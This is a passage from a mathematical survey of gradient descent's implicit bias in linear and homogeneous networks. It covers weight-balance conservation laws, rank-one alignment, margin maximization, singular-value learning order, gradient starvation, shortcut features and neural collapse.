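Du, Hu and Lee (2018) state this general form of the law in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*. The weights are balanced if every $C_k$ is zero.

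Both Gram matrices have one row and one column per hidden unit between the two layers. The diagonal of the law therefore says that, for each unit, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights is constant. In ReLU networks, only this diagonal part holds. Summing over the units shows that $\|W_k\|_F^2-\|W_{k+1}\|_F^2$ is also constant, so no layer can grow to infinity alone.

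The derivation of the law does not depend on the form of the loss or the number of outputs. The rank-one result comes from applying the law to a network whose last layer has a single row.

### How rank one passes down the network

Take two layers and write the last one as $W_2=a^\top$. The law becomes

$$W_1W_1^\top=aa^\top+C,$$

where $aa^\top$ has rank one and a single non-zero eigenvalue, $\|a\|^2$. Adding a symmetric matrix of spectral norm at most 1 moves each eigenvalue by at most 1. Suppose $C$ has norm at most 1 and $\|a\|^2$ has reached 100. Then the largest eigenvalue of $W_1W_1^\top$ is at least 99 and all the others are at most 1. The eigenvalues are the squared singular values of $W_1$, so its top singular value is at least $\sqrt{99}\approx9.95$ and its second is at most 1. The top output direction of $W_1$ is also within 0.6 degrees of $a$, which is the only input direction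 of the last layer.

If training continues until $\|a\|^2=10{,}000$, the top singular value is at least 99.99, and the bound on the second is still 1. The second singular value need not shrink. For example, if $W_1$ starts as the $2\times2$ identity matrix, $a$ starts as $(1,0)$, and the only training input is $(1,0)$, then only the top left entry of $W_1$ and the first entry of $a$ ever receive a gradient. When $a$ reaches $(10,0)$, $W_1$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 1. Its second singular value is still 1 but makes up a smaller share of the total.

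In a deeper network the argument repeats. We have just seen that $W_{L-1}$ has one large singular value and a bounded remainder. The same is then true of $W_{L-1}^\top W_{L-1}$, which differs from $W_{L-2}W_{L-2}^\top$ by another constant matrix, and so on down to the first layer. Ji and Telgarsky bound everything except the top singular value at once:

$$\|W_k\|_F^2-\|W_k\|_2^2\le D,\qquad D=\max_j\|W_j(0)\|_F^2-\|W_L(0)\|_F^2+\sum_{j<L}\|C_j\|_2 .$$

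The number $D$ depends only on the starting point. Dividing by $\|W_k\|_2^2$ shows that the stable rank of layer $k$ is at most $1+D/\|W_k\|_2^2$, which tends to 1 as the layer grows. The alignment bound has a similar form:

$$\langle v_{k+1},u_k\rangle^2\ge1-\frac{D+\|W_{k+1}(0)\|_2^2+\|W_k(0)\|_2^2}{\|W_{k+1}\|_2^2}.$$

### Why the loss reaches zero

These bounds are uninformative until the weights are large, so the proof must also show that the weights grow. The loss soon falls strictly below its value for a zero network and never rises again, so the product $w$ stays away from zero. If the layers stayed within some fixed size, the gradient of the first layer would stay above a positive constant in norm, and gradient descent would eventually lower the loss by more than its starting value. This is impossible, so the weights must outgrow every fixed size.

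The proof needs alignment to show that the network fits the data at all, because large layers can have a small product if they are misaligned. Once the layers are large and aligned, their product is large too. The length of the first layer's gradient is the length of $W_L\cdots W_2$ times the length of $g$. If the loss stayed above some positive value, $g$ could not approach zero, so this gradient would stay large and the loss would again have to fall by an infinite amount.

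The first layer aligns with the maximum-margin direction $\hat u$ for the same reason a single layer does. When the support vectors span the data, any component of $w$ perpendicular to $\hat u$ lowers the lead of at least one support vector, and that vector's contribution to the gradient grows exponentially as its lead falls. Once the perpendicular component exceeds a fixed size, gradient descent can therefore no longer increase the part of $W_1$ perpendicular to $\hat u$. Since $W_1$ grows without limit, almost all of it ends up along $\hat u$.

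Late in training, the first $k$ layers together act approximately like a multiple of $u_k\hat u^\top$, so they map the whole dataset approximately onto the line through $u_k$. This is also the top input direction of the next layer, so from the second layer on, aligning the layers with each other also aligns the weights with the features. This argument doesn't cover the first layer, because its input is the raw data, whose main direction may be unrelated to the class.

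### The effect of the initial scale

With an ordinary random start, the layers can approach rank one extremely slowly. Consider a two-layer network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, whose initial weights are random with variance 1/1000. The squared Frobenius norm of $W_1$ starts at about 1,000, spread over many singular values, while that of the last layer starts at about 1. By the conservation law, the squared singular values of $W_1$ below the top one add up to roughly 1,000 throughout training. The stable rank of $W_1$ therefore falls to 2 only when the top squared singular value is also about 1,000, and the product $w$ then has a norm of about 1,000. If the maximum margin is 0.1 and $w$ points in the right direction, the smallest lead is 100 and the loss on that example is about $4\times10^{-44}$, far below the loss at which ordinary training stops.

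If we multiply all the initial weights by 0.01, every term in the conserved difference shrinks by a factor of 10,000, so the lower singular values contribute only about 0.1. When the squared norm of the last layer reaches 1, the stable rank of $W_1$ is already down to about 1.1. The product then has norm about 1, so with inputs of length at most 1 no lead is much above 1, and every example still has a logistic loss of at least about 0.31. The layers therefore align before the network has fitted the data, rather than long after, as they do with the larger initial weights. Smaller initial weights also make training slow at first, because all the gradients vanish when every weight is zero.

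If the layers start exactly balanced, then $D=0$ and every layer has rank one throughout training. But with one output, balanced layers already have rank one at initialization, so training only preserves that structure.

With finite steps, the conservation law holds only approximately, because each step of size $\eta$ adds an error proportional to $\eta^2$. Ji and Telgarsky choose steps small enough that the loss never rises, which keeps the total error below twice the initial loss times the largest step size. This bounded error is negligible once the weights are large, so their theorem carries over to gradient descent. The error can still matter early in training. With an initial loss of 0.69 and steps of up to 0.1, the bound is 0.14, which is more than the 0.1 left over in the small-start example.

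The step sizes that the proof requires also shrink quickly as the layers' norms grow. For three layers and the logistic loss, the step size must be below about 0.000004 once any layer's norm has reached 9. The proof does not cover the constant step sizes commonly used in practice.

### A global optimum in weight space

For homogeneous networks in general, we know only that the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of the margin problem. For fully connected linear networks with one output, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) prove in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that this point is a global optimum, meaning that no weights $\theta=(W_1,\dots,W_L)$ with a smaller norm give every example a lead of at least 1.

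Their argument amounts to a chain of inequalities. If $\gamma$ is the largest margin of any unit-length linear classifier, then any weights that meet the constraints satisfy

$$\sum_k\|W_k\|_F^2\;\ge\;L\Big(\prod_k\|W_k\|_F\Big)^{2/L}\ge\;L\,\|W_L\cdots W_1\|^{2/L}\ge\;L\,\gamma^{-2/L}.$$

The first step is an equality when all layers have the same norm, and the second when the layers have rank one and are aligned. The third is an equality when the product is the smallest one that meets the constraints, and this product points in the maximum-margin direction. Gradient flow meets all three conditions in the limit. It meets the first because the conservation law keeps the difference between the layers' squared norms constant, so the difference becomes negligible relative to the norms as they grow.

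A maximum-margin product would not be enough by itself. Two aligned rank-one layers with norms 10 and 0.1 have the same product as two with norms 1 and 1, but their squared norms add up to 100.01 instead of 2. (For ReLU networks the global guarantee fails even with two layers.)

The same calculation explains why depth does not change the classifier in this case. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that the smallest total squared norm of the weights that can produce a given $w$ is $L\|w\|^{2/L}$. This increases with $\|w\|$ at every depth, so making the weights small always means making $w$ short.

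### Diagonal and convolutional networks

The result changes if some weights are missing. In a diagonal linear network, every layer except the last is a diagonal matrix, so each input coordinate passes through its own chain of $L$ weights. The coefficient $w_j$ is the product of the weights in chain $j$. The smallest total squared norm for a given $w$ is now

$$L\sum_j|w_j|^{2/L}.$$

With two layers this is proportional to the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which favours classifiers that use few inputs. More layers strengthen this effect. Take a single example with label-multiplied input $(1,2)$. The shortest $w$ that gives a lead of 1 is $(0.2,0.4)$, and a fully connected network tends to that direction. The $w$ with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm also giving a lead of 1 is $(0,0.5)$, which ignores the first input.

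Diagonal layers need not tend to rank one either. If the examples are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the classifier must use both coordinates, and the first layer of a two-layer diagonal network tends, up to signs, to a multiple of the identity matrix, which has stable rank 2. The rank-one argument requires the law to hold for the whole Gram matrix, but the diagonal architecture fixes the off-diagonal weights at zero, so only the diagonal part of the law remains.

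A convolutional layer slides one filter along the input. If the filter is as long as the input and wraps around at the ends, the layer multiplies each Fourier coefficient of the input by a separate factor. The network is then diagonal in the Fourier basis, and the same penalty applies to the Fourier coefficients of $w$, so training favours classifiers that use few frequencies.

Gunasekar and colleagues prove that these penalties govern the limit, but they assume that the loss tends to zero and that both the weights and the gradient with respect to $w$ converge in direction. For convolutional networks, they also assume that the phases of the Fourier coefficients converge. With more than two layers, the limit is only a first-order stationary point. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi remove some of these assumptions in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020). They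 prove that the loss tends to zero if every earlier weight in each chain starts larger in absolute value than the chain's last weight. The conserved differences then keep the earlier weights away from zero, so no chain can get stuck there. They still assume that the gradient with respect to $w$ converges in direction. In the conference version, they claimed not to need this assumption, but they later withdrew the claim.

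Some condition on the initialization is necessary. Vardi and colleagues use the input $(1,2)$ again and start both layers of a diagonal network at $(1,0)$. The second chain never moves, because each of its weights has a gradient proportional to the other and both start at zero. The network ends up using only the weaker input. This solution is not even a local optimum, since shifting a little weight to the second chain could keep the margin at 1 and reduce the norm. But each layer is optimal when the other is held fixed, so any improvement has to change both.

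A weight is unlikely to start at exactly zero, but starting near zero has almost the same effect. If both layers start at $(1,0.001)$, the second chain grows like the square of the first, so it must eventually overtake it. But it only catches up when both weights in each layer have reached 1,000, and by then the lead is three million. The $\ell_1$ result therefore holds in the limit but is irrelevant to any actual training run.

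Much less is known about shorter filters. Vardi and colleagues construct a network that applies one filter to two separate patches of the input, and show that gradient flow on it can again end at a KKT point that is not a local optimum.

### What changes with several outputs

With $K$ classes, the last layer has $K$ rows. The conservation law still holds, with a $K$-column matrix in place of $g$, but the last layer no longer has to have rank one.

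With three or more classes, the product of the layers cannot tend to rank one and still classify correctly. A rank-one product $us^\top$ gives an input $x$ the logits $(s^\top x)\,u$. The predicted class is the one with the largest entry of $u$ if $s^\top x$ is positive and the one with the smallest entry if it is negative, so the product can predict only two classes. With two classes and a softmax output, the rank-one argument still holds with a slightly larger constant, because training leaves the sum of the last layer's rows unchanged and only their difference grows.

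For general $K$, the same reasoning leaves at most $K-1$ growing directions in the last layer. Applying the law down the network as before shows that all singular values from the $K$-th onward stay bounded in every layer. The law does not determine the relative sizes of the growing singular values, including whether they end up equal.

Alignment, however, still holds in the limit. Under the conditions of Lyu and Li's theorem, the norms grow to infinity, so the constant $C_k$ becomes negligible and the normalised Gram matrices of adjacent layers approach each other. If a singular value's share of the norm stays positive and distinct from the other shares, its output direction must line up with an input direction of the next layer. When singular values are equal, only the subspaces spanned by their directions have to match.

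Depth may also change which classifier gradient descent favours. For two layers, the smallest total squared norm that produces a matrix $W$ is twice its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Training a single layer minimises the Frobenius norm instead. A classifier with singular values 2 and 2 has a smaller squared Frobenius norm than one with singular values 3 and 0.5 (8 against 9.25), but a larger nuclear norm (4 against 3.5). Gunasekar and colleagues conjecture that the preference for few large singular values strengthens as more layers are added. Even if they are right, gradient flow might stop at a KKT point that is not the optimum.

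Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues (2020), in *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks*, ask for more than alignment in the limit. They call a network aligned if all the singular vectors of adjacent layers match, not just the top ones. They then look for a starting point from which the network fits the data perfectly, stays aligned at every step, and never changes the singular vectors of its middle layers. With one output such a start exists for any loss, on any data that gradient descent can fit. With several outputs it usually does not. For squared loss and three or more square layers, it exists exactly when two orthogonal matrices $U$ and $V$ make both

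$$U^\top YX^\top V\quad\text{and}\quad V^\top XX^\top V$$

diagonal, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs and those of $Y$ the targets. Reconstructing the input meets this condition, as does factorising a matrix, but ordinary classification data generally do not.

Convolutional layers make alignment even harder. A network whose layers are convolutions with $3\times3$ filters can be aligned and also reconstruct 16 generic $4\times4$ images exactly only if every layer multiplies its input by a constant. This theorem is about exact fits, which training with cross-entropy never reaches.

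For cross-entropy, the evidence comes from an experiment in which Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a fully connected linear network with two hidden layers on 256 linearly separable images of handwritten digits. Alignment did not persist, as with squared loss. This is consistent with the limiting argument above because their definition of alignment also requires the singular vectors to stay fixed. Under gradient flow, adjacent layers of a balanced network with several outputs stay aligned throughout training, but the directions they share can change.

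## Which singular values grow first?

When training starts from small weights, the singular values that grow first belong to the directions along which the inputs correlate most strongly with the classes. These singular values do not always end up largest, as the three-class example for a single layer showed.

### The gradient at zero logits

When all the logits are zero, softmax gives every class a probability of $1/K$, whatever the input. For a linear classifier whose inputs are the columns of $X$, minus the gradient is then the fixed matrix

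$$M=\Big(Y-\tfrac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big)X^\top,$$

where $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ is a matrix of ones. Row $k$ of $M$ is the sum of the inputs in class $k$, minus $1/K$ of the sum of all the inputs. A direction therefore has a large singular value in $M$ if it is strong, occurs in many examples and differs between classes. That is why the horizontal direction got no weight in the earlier example with inputs $(\pm10,\pm1)$.

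A single layer that starts from zero first moves along $W\approx tM$. All its singular values grow at once, in proportion to those of $M$. With two layers, the growth is exponential. While the logits are still close to zero,

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^\top M,\qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt}=MW_1^\top .$$

Let $s$ be a singular value of $M$ with output direction $u$ and input direction $v$, and let $p=W_2^\top u$ and $q=W_1v$. Then $dp/dt=sq$ and $dq/dt=sp$, so $p+q$ grows like $e^{st}$ while $p-q$ shrinks like $e^{-st}$. As a result, $p$ and $q$ align, and the component of $W_2W_1$ along this pair of directions, $u^\top W_2W_1v=p^\top q$, grows like $e^{2st}$. Between $t=0$ and $t=1$, this component grows by a factor of about 3,000 if $s=4$ and about 7 if $s=1$.

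### The mode equation under squared loss

To follow the growth beyond this first stage, we need to know how the gradient changes as the network learns. This is easy to work out for squared loss. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations for deep linear networks trained with squared loss. They assumed whitened inputs, meaning that $XX^\top$ is the identity matrix. The best linear map is then the correlation matrix between targets and inputs.

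Suppose the singular vectors of the layers start aligned with each other and, at the two ends of the network, with those of the correlation matrix. The problem then splits into separate modes, one for each singular value $s$ of the correlation matrix. The loss on each mode is $\tfrac12(s-a)^2$, where $a$ is the matching singular value of the product of the layers.

If the weights are balanced, all $L$ layers have the same singular value $b$ in this mode, so $a=b^L$, and the conservation law keeps them equal. By the chain rule,

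$$\frac{db}{dt}=b^{L-1}(s-a).$$

Since $da/dt=Lb^{L-1}\,db/dt$, and $b^{2L-2}=a^{2-2/L}$, this gives the mode equation:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=L\,a^{2-2/L}\,(s-a).$$

For two layers the right-hand side is $2a(s-a)$. The mode grows exponentially at first and levels off as it approaches its target. Starting from $a_0$, it reaches the value $a$ at time

$$t=\frac1{2s}\ln\frac{a\,(s-a_0)}{a_0\,(s-a)}.$$

If both modes start at 0.001, the one with target 4 reaches half its target value at $t=1.04$, and the one with target 1 does so at $t=3.45$. At $t=2$ the first has almost reached its target and the second is still at 0.05, so the product is close to rank one even though its target has rank two.

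The aligned start is a strong assumption, but small random weights give similar results. Saxe and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network on 32 orthogonal inputs, each with 1,000 target features generated from a tree of categories. The modes closely followed the formula. The modes of a network with a tanh nonlinearity did too, although the researchers expect the tanh network's agreement to depend on the task.

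### How depth widens the gaps

The factor $a^{2-2/L}$ separates the modes. With one layer it equals 1, and the speed depends only on the distance left to the target. With more layers, the speed also depends on the singular value's current size, and small values grow slowly. A mode that gets ahead therefore speeds up relative to the others. The table shows the same two modes, with targets 4 and 1, in networks of different depth, with both modes starting at 0.001.

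| Layers | Strong mode halfway | Weak mode halfway | Weak mode when the strong one is halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 3.45 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 2.37 | 9.15 | 0.002 |

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, prove a more general growth law. For gradient flow from balanced weights, each singular value $\sigma_r$ of the product $W$ changes at the rate

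$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt}=L\,\sigma_r^{2-2/L}\,g_r,\qquad g_r=-u_r^\top\,\nabla\ell(W)\,v_r,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss as a function of $W$. The number $g_r$ measures how strongly the gradient pushes in that singular direction. The law needs no whitened inputs, and the singular vectors may move. Whenever they stop moving, they must be aligned with the singular vectors of the gradient.

Arora and colleagues illustrate the effect of depth with a network fitting a single measurement of a matrix under squared loss. All the directions share one error, so the ratio between how strongly the loss pushes any two of them stays fixed, and the weaker one stops growing once the stronger one has removed that error. Suppose the ratio is 4 to 1 and both singular values start at 0.001. With two layers, the weaker one is at 0.0067 when the stronger one reaches 2. With three layers, the weaker one can never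 exceed 0.0024, however large the stronger one becomes.

They also tested the law on matrix completion, where the network sees some entries of a matrix and predicts the rest. One task used 2,000 entries of a $100\times100$ matrix of rank 5, and the other used 10,000 film ratings. In both, singular values grew more abruptly in deeper networks, which ended with lower effective rank. When few entries were available, the networks found solutions with a lower effective rank but a larger nuclear norm than the solution that minimises the nuclear norm. This counts against an older conjecture that gradient descent from small weights minimises the nuclear norm. These experiments also used squared loss.

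### Small starts and stepwise rank growth

The order of learning is clearest when the initial weights are tiny. In the two-layer example, the weak mode takes 2.4 times as long as the strong one to get halfway to its target if both start at 0.1, 3.3 times as long if they start at 0.001, and 3.6 times as long if they start at one millionth. As the starting value approaches zero, this ratio tends to 4, which is the strong mode's target divided by the weak mode's. The initial delay also grows, but if time is rescaled to remove that growth, each mode in the limit jumps from zero to its target at a time proportional to $1/s$.

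Between jumps the loss hardly changes because the network is near a saddle point, where the modes it has learned have no error left and the others are too small to have much gradient. In *A Dynamics Theory of Implicit Regularization in Deep Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, Cao, Qian and colleagues (2022) study this for gradient descent with finite steps. They prove that reconstructing a matrix of rank $R$ takes $R$ stages of escaping from saddle points, so stopping early gives a matrix of lower rank.

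With squared loss, the initial scale can also change the final solution when many solutions fit the data, because the weights stop at a finite size. In regression with diagonal linear networks, Yun and colleagues prove that the solution minimises a quantity between a weighted $\ell_1$ norm, for very small initial weights, and a weighted $\ell_2$ norm, for large ones. In their classification theorem, which uses the exponential loss, the initial scale does not appear in the limiting penalty.

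### What carries over to cross-entropy

The general growth law requires only that the loss be analytic (locally equal to its Taylor series). *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) points out that cross-entropy meets this condition. The factor $L\sigma^{2-2/L}$ therefore also applies to cross-entropy, and small singular values again grow slowly at first.

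The push $g_r$ is where the losses differ. Under squared loss with whitened inputs it is $s-a$, which depends on one mode only. Under cross-entropy it depends on the predicted probabilities, and these depend on all the modes together. Near zero logits, the softmax is approximately

$$P\approx\tfrac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\tfrac1K\Big(I-\tfrac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big)Z .$$

To this order, the gradient is linear in the logits, as it is under squared loss, so the modes separate if the inputs are whitened. But the approximation fails well before any mode could level off. With two classes, when the correct class's logit is larger by $m$, the linear formula gives the wrong class a probability of $\tfrac12-\tfrac m4$, which reaches zero at $m=2$. The true probability at $m=2$ is 0.119, so the weights keep growing.

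Garrod and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer linear model with equally frequent classes and a special starting point. While the logits are small, each singular value follows its own S-shaped curve, as under squared loss. Training soon leaves this regime, and the softmax then couples the modes. A second theorem shows that in a wide network starting from small random weights, the logits first approach a multiple of the centred label matrix, which has $K-1$ equal singular values. When the classes are equally frequent and the features can move freely, no direction starts growing ahead of the others, and an order appears only when the data are uneven.

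### Frequent classes and next-token prediction

Unequal class sizes are the simplest case. Suppose two classes have ten times as many examples as two others, and the features are free variables, as in the unconstrained features model. With one-hot labels, the gradient at zero logits is determined by the centred label matrix, which has three non-zero singular values. If each rare class has one example, they are:

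- $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$, for the difference between the two frequent classes;
- $\sqrt{5.5}\approx2.35$, for frequent against rare;
- 1, for the difference between the two rare classes.

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) tested this order by training a three-layer convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each frequent class and 10 of each rare one. At the start, the network put every image in one of the frequent classes. By step 13, it distinguished the two frequent classes but still misclassified the rare ones. By step 55, it confused only the rare classes with each other, and by step 60 it made no mistakes. This matches the predicted order, although the theory was not precise enough to predict the step numbers.

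The analysis mainly concerns next-token prediction, the task of guessing the next word or word fragment from the text before it. A context can have several correct continuations, so the labels are no longer one-hot. The training data is represented by a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average from its entries gives a centred matrix, whose singular vectors group tokens that occur in similar contexts. In a small artificial dataset about organisms, the strongest direction separates animals from plants, and the next separates mammals from other animals.

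A two-layer transformer trained on these data learned the broad distinctions first. By epoch 20 it recognised contexts that fit any animal or any plant. It learned narrower distinctions, such as living in water or reproducing with pollen, between epochs 40 and 200. In a separate simulation with cross-entropy, the singular values of the logit matrix grew without limit but kept their order, and those that ended up largest were the first to grow rapidly.

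The proof behind this is for squared loss. It replaces the cross-entropy problem with fitting the logits to the centred matrix, then applies the two-layer mode equation, so a direction with singular value $\sigma$ appears at a time proportional to $1/\sigma$. This replacement is an assumption that may not hold for language, because the matrix records only whether a token ever follows a context, while the cross-entropy gradient at zero logits also depends on how often it does and how common the context is. The two agree for one-hot labels with equally weighted examples, but on real text they could lead the model to learn the directions in a different order. Zhao and Thrampoulidis say that the dynamics of cross-entropy remain poorly understood even in such simple models. Their theory also assumes at least as many feature dimensions as tokens, whereas language models usually have far fewer.

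Reweighting the training examples changes the order. If each training example from a frequent class counts for a tenth as much in the squared loss, all three singular values in the example above become equal. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that the network then learns all the distinctions at the same time, and they confirm this in a simulation.

A direction learned late can still be important. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) examines the unembedding, the final matrix that turns a language model's features into logits. A singular value of this matrix measures a direction's effect on the whole vocabulary, counting every token equally, but a prediction usually depends on the differences between a few plausible tokens. The singular value is a reasonable guide to a direction's importance over most of the spectrum, but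 it understates the importance of some of the smallest directions, along which the plausible tokens differ most.

### Gradient starvation

Under cross-entropy, a feature learned early can also hold back the ones that come after it. Suppose every example has the label-multiplied input $(c,1)$, so that both features predict the class perfectly and the first is $c$ times as strong. With a linear classifier, the exponential loss and a start from zero, gradient flow gives

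$$w_2(t)=\frac{\ln\big(1+(c^2+1)\,t\big)}{c^2+1}.$$

At $t=1000$, the weight on the second feature is 6.9 if the first feature is absent, 1.7 if $c=2$, and 0.11 if $c=10$. The second feature is equally informative in all three cases, but a stronger first feature makes the lead large sooner, which shrinks the gradient for both features.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It showed that when one feature is present in every example of a class and another in only some, the frequent feature slows the learning of the rare one. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined the effect more generally, saying that one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy with a small penalty on the weights, for two classes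 and two weakly coupled features of unequal strength. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights, an approximation for very wide networks whose features barely change during training.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises the squared logits instead of the weights. The loss then has a finite minimum, and a strong feature can no longer lower it by making the logits ever larger. In their analysis, this penalty removes the coupling between features altogether.

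One test used images of handwritten digits, coloured so that the colour agreed with the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, and a network that never saw the colours reached 73.0%. With spectral decoupling, the network still learned the colour but was less confident in it, so the shape of the digit could outweigh the colour. Another test was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst group from 40% to 83%, but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. Both results depended on tuning. In the digit test, all the methods used the test environment to choose their settings, and the photograph test used a modified penalty with four tuned parameters.

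Whether longer training would end starvation depends on the exceptions in the data. In the linear example it would not, because the maximum-margin direction is $(c,1)$, so the strong feature keeps its advantage however long training runs. But adding a single example at $(0,1)$, where the strong feature is missing, changes the maximum-margin direction to $(0,1)$, and the classifier would eventually rely almost entirely on the second feature.

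On real data, a model can also fit such exceptions through the noise in individual examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 input coordinates. One coordinate always gave the correct label. Another was ten times as large but agreed with the label only 90% of the time. The remaining 298 were noise. On test data where the large coordinate was wrong 90% of the time, accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data. The classifier used the large coordinate for most training examples and fitted the exceptions through their noise.

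Puli and colleagues prove that, with enough noise coordinates and a strong enough shortcut, the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the reliable feature. Training longer does not help in this case, because training approaches this classifier in the limit. They propose losses that rise again once an example's lead passes a threshold, which favours equal leads on all examples. In their linear problem, when there are more examples than coordinates, only the reliable feature can give exactly equal leads.

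LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, extend the theory to a network whose features change during training. They train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network with the logistic loss and small steps, drawing fresh examples at every step so that the network cannot memorise noise. Each input consists of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers are equal, which no linear classifier can detect. The third number is a shortcut that agrees with the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

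The network learns the shortcut first, and its weight on it grows exponentially. Once the leads on most examples are large, the gradient shrinks and the true rule remains suppressed. If $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$, the network reaches nearly perfect accuracy on examples where the shortcut works and nearly zero on the rest. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. The theorem covers a finite training run and does not rule out later recovery. When $\lambda$ stays fixed as $d$ grows, LaBonte and Muthukumar find preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule, using a separate group of neurons, while keeping the shortcut.

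## With many classes, do the singular values end up equal?

When a network learns $K$ equally frequent classes, its last weight matrix tends towards $K-1$ equal singular values instead of one dominant one. This equality is part of neural collapse, a symmetric arrangement of features and weights that Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 after training image classifiers well past perfect training accuracy. For gradient flow on cross-entropy, convergence to equal singular values has been proved only for a simplified model with specially chosen initial weights. The singular values end up unequal when some classes are more frequent than others, and they can also end up unequal when several trained layers sit above the features.

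### What neural collapse is

The last layer turns a feature vector $h$ into the logits $Wh$. Neural collapse has four parts:

- The feature vectors of each class gather at their class mean.
- The class means, measured from their overall average, have equal lengths, and the angle between any two of them has cosine $-1/(K-1)$.
- Each row of $W$ points in the same direction as the mean of its class.
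- The network therefore chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the feature vector.

Three class means form a flat star with angles of 120°, and four point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, with angles of 109.5°. The technical name for this arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame. The inner products between the rows of $W$ are then proportional to the entries of

$$S=I-\tfrac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top .$$

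This matrix leaves any vector whose entries sum to zero unchanged and sends the all-ones vector to zero. It therefore has $K-1$ eigenvalues equal to 1 and one equal to 0, so $W$ has $K-1$ equal singular values. With ten classes, the stable rank of $W$ is 9.

Most of the theory concerns the unconstrained features model, which *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) defined. It assumes that the rest of the network is flexible enough to give each training example any feature vector. The feature matrix $H$ is then a free variable, and gradient flow trains it together with $W$:

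$$\frac{dW}{dt}=(Y-P)H^\top,\qquad \frac{dH}{dt}=W^\top(Y-P).$$

This is the same as a two-layer linear network in which each example has its own one-hot input. The model has no features for new inputs, so it cannot describe how a network generalises.

### Why equal singular values give the largest margin

The margin problem for this model is to minimise $\|W\|_F^2+\|H\|_F^2$ while every lead is at least 1. As we saw for two-layer linear networks, the smallest value of this sum for a given logit matrix $Z$ is twice the nuclear norm of $Z$, which is the sum of its singular values. The problem is therefore to find the logit matrix with the smallest sum of singular values among those whose leads are all at least 1.

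With one example per class, symmetry shows that $Z=S$ is a minimizer of the nuclear norm under the constraints. Relabelling the classes changes neither the nuclear norm of $Z$ nor whether it meets the constraints. The nuclear norm is convex, so replacing $Z$ by its average over all relabellings cannot increase it. The average has equal diagonal entries and equal off-diagonal entries, so it has the form $\alpha I+\beta\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$. Every lead is then $\alpha$, and the singular values are $\alpha$, repeated $K-1$ times, and $|\alpha+K\beta|$. Their sum is smallest under the constraints when $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=-1/K$, which gives $Z=S$.

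A single dominant singular value is impossible here, because a rank-one product can predict only two classes. But a rank between 1 and $K-1$ can be enough. For four classes, the matrix

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}B&0\\0&B\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{with}\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

classifies every example correctly with a smallest lead of 1, and its only non-zero singular values are 2 and 2. Its nuclear norm is 4, against 3 for $S$. Dividing the smallest lead by the total squared norm of the weights and features gives 1/8 for this matrix and 1/6 for collapse.

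*How Gradient Descent Separates Data with Neural Collapse* proves that collapse is the global optimum of the margin problem for any number of equally frequent classes. It also proves that, once the total loss is below $\log 2$, gradient flow can converge only to the direction of a KKT point. But the paired matrix above is also the direction of a KKT point. If $W$ and $H$ both start proportional to it, the gradient is parallel to the weights, so gradient flow scales them up without changing their direction.

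Weights with the same norm and a lower loss exist arbitrarily close to this point, so the point is a saddle. The paper argues that the noise in stochastic gradient descent would push training away from such saddles. This left open whether gradient flow, which has no noise, reaches collapse, and how long it might stay near a saddle first.

### How a Hadamard basis freezes the singular vectors

Under squared loss, aligned initial weights keep their singular vectors and only the singular values change. Softmax usually destroys this property, because exponentiating the entries of a matrix changes its singular vectors. Garrod and colleagues found a basis in which it does not. The basis consists of the columns of a Sylvester–Hadamard matrix, which for four classes is

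$$\Phi=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

We double the size of the matrix by arranging three copies of it and one negated copy in a $2\times2$ block, so the number of classes must be a power of two.

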